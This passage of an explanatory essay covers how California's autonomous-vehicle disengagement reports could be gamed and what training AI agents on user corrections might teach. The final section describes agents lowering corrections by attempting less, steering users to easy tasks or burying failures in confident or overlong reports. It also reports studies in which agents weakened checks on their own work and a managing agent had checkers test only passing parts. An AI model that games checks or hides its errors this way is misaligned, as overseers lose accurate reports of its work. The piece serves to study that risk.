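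They also drove on different roads. The reports gave the type of road for each disengagement, but the miles only as a monthly total for each car. Suppose two companies both have one disengagement per 10,000 freeway miles and one per 1,000 city miles:

| | Freeway miles | City miles | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| Company Y | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 + 90 = 91 |

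Company Y looks almost five times as bad with identical technology, and a reader of the reports couldn't correct for this.

A company that wanted a lower number could choose easier roads, interpret "requires" narrowly, or tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would improve the figures but make testing more dangerous. The rule didn't prevent any of these, but that isn't evidence that any company did them.

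Industry commenters argued that the reports were a burden and included many routine takeovers unrelated to safety. The DMV agreed and dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would instead have extended them to cars already in commercial service. Precautionary takeovers may still be worth recording, since they can be an early sign of trouble and they take up the driver's attention even when they are not.

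Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists other required data, including hard braking, stranded vehicles, collisions and miles traveled. Companies must also submit a safety case, an explanation of how the vehicle works backed by evidence on at least 14 safety topics, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) by the law firm Covington, which expects challenges to the rules.

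Using several measures makes it harder to look good by improving just one, but each still has weaknesses. In its comments on a draft, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), supported the reports on hard braking but noted that a sudden stop can reflect either excellent or risky driving. It asked for mileage by county and large city, which the draft didn't include and which would help with the problem of companies X and Y. It also warned that a car waiting half an hour for remote help might not count as stranded.

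The agency's letter also describes the burden shifting to other people. City dispatchers and emergency crews waited up to 90 minutes for a company's staff to reach a stuck car, and crews sometimes moved the cars themselves. A count of the company's own interventions would leave out that work.

### What training on corrections might teach an agent

Suppose a developer trains an agent with a reward that drops whenever a person corrects it. The number of corrections depends on the opportunities for error, the error rate and the detection rate, so the agent could increase its reward by lowering any of them. The developer wants it to make fewer errors, but it could instead attempt less, for example by steering users toward easy tasks. It could also make its errors harder to notice by writing confident summaries, or reports so long that users miss the mention of a failed test.

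The agent wouldn't need to intend any of this. Avoiding an error and hiding one earn the same reward if the person never finds out, so training could reinforce whichever is easier.

There is evidence that agents sometimes do such things. In addition to overselling, Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening the checks on their own work in 1.9% of sessions in Baumann and colleagues' collection. Almost half of those cases involved a single user. In a second attempt at the pocketpy translation, Wang and colleagues removed the managing agent's option to give up. The managing agent then told the checking agents to test only the parts that already passed, which met the workflow's formal rules without really checking the work.

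Neither study traced this behavior to a reward for fewer corrections. Training with such a reward could plausibly make the behavior more common, but this is a conjecture. The effect might be small if users discover most hidden errors soon enough for the reward to reflect them, or if the developer also trains the agent to report its failures.

A developer could test the conjecture by training one copy of an agent on users' corrections and another on errors found by a full independent check, then giving both the same new tasks and checking all their work. If the first copy had learned to hide errors, its results would look like agent B's, with fewer corrections but just as many errors.
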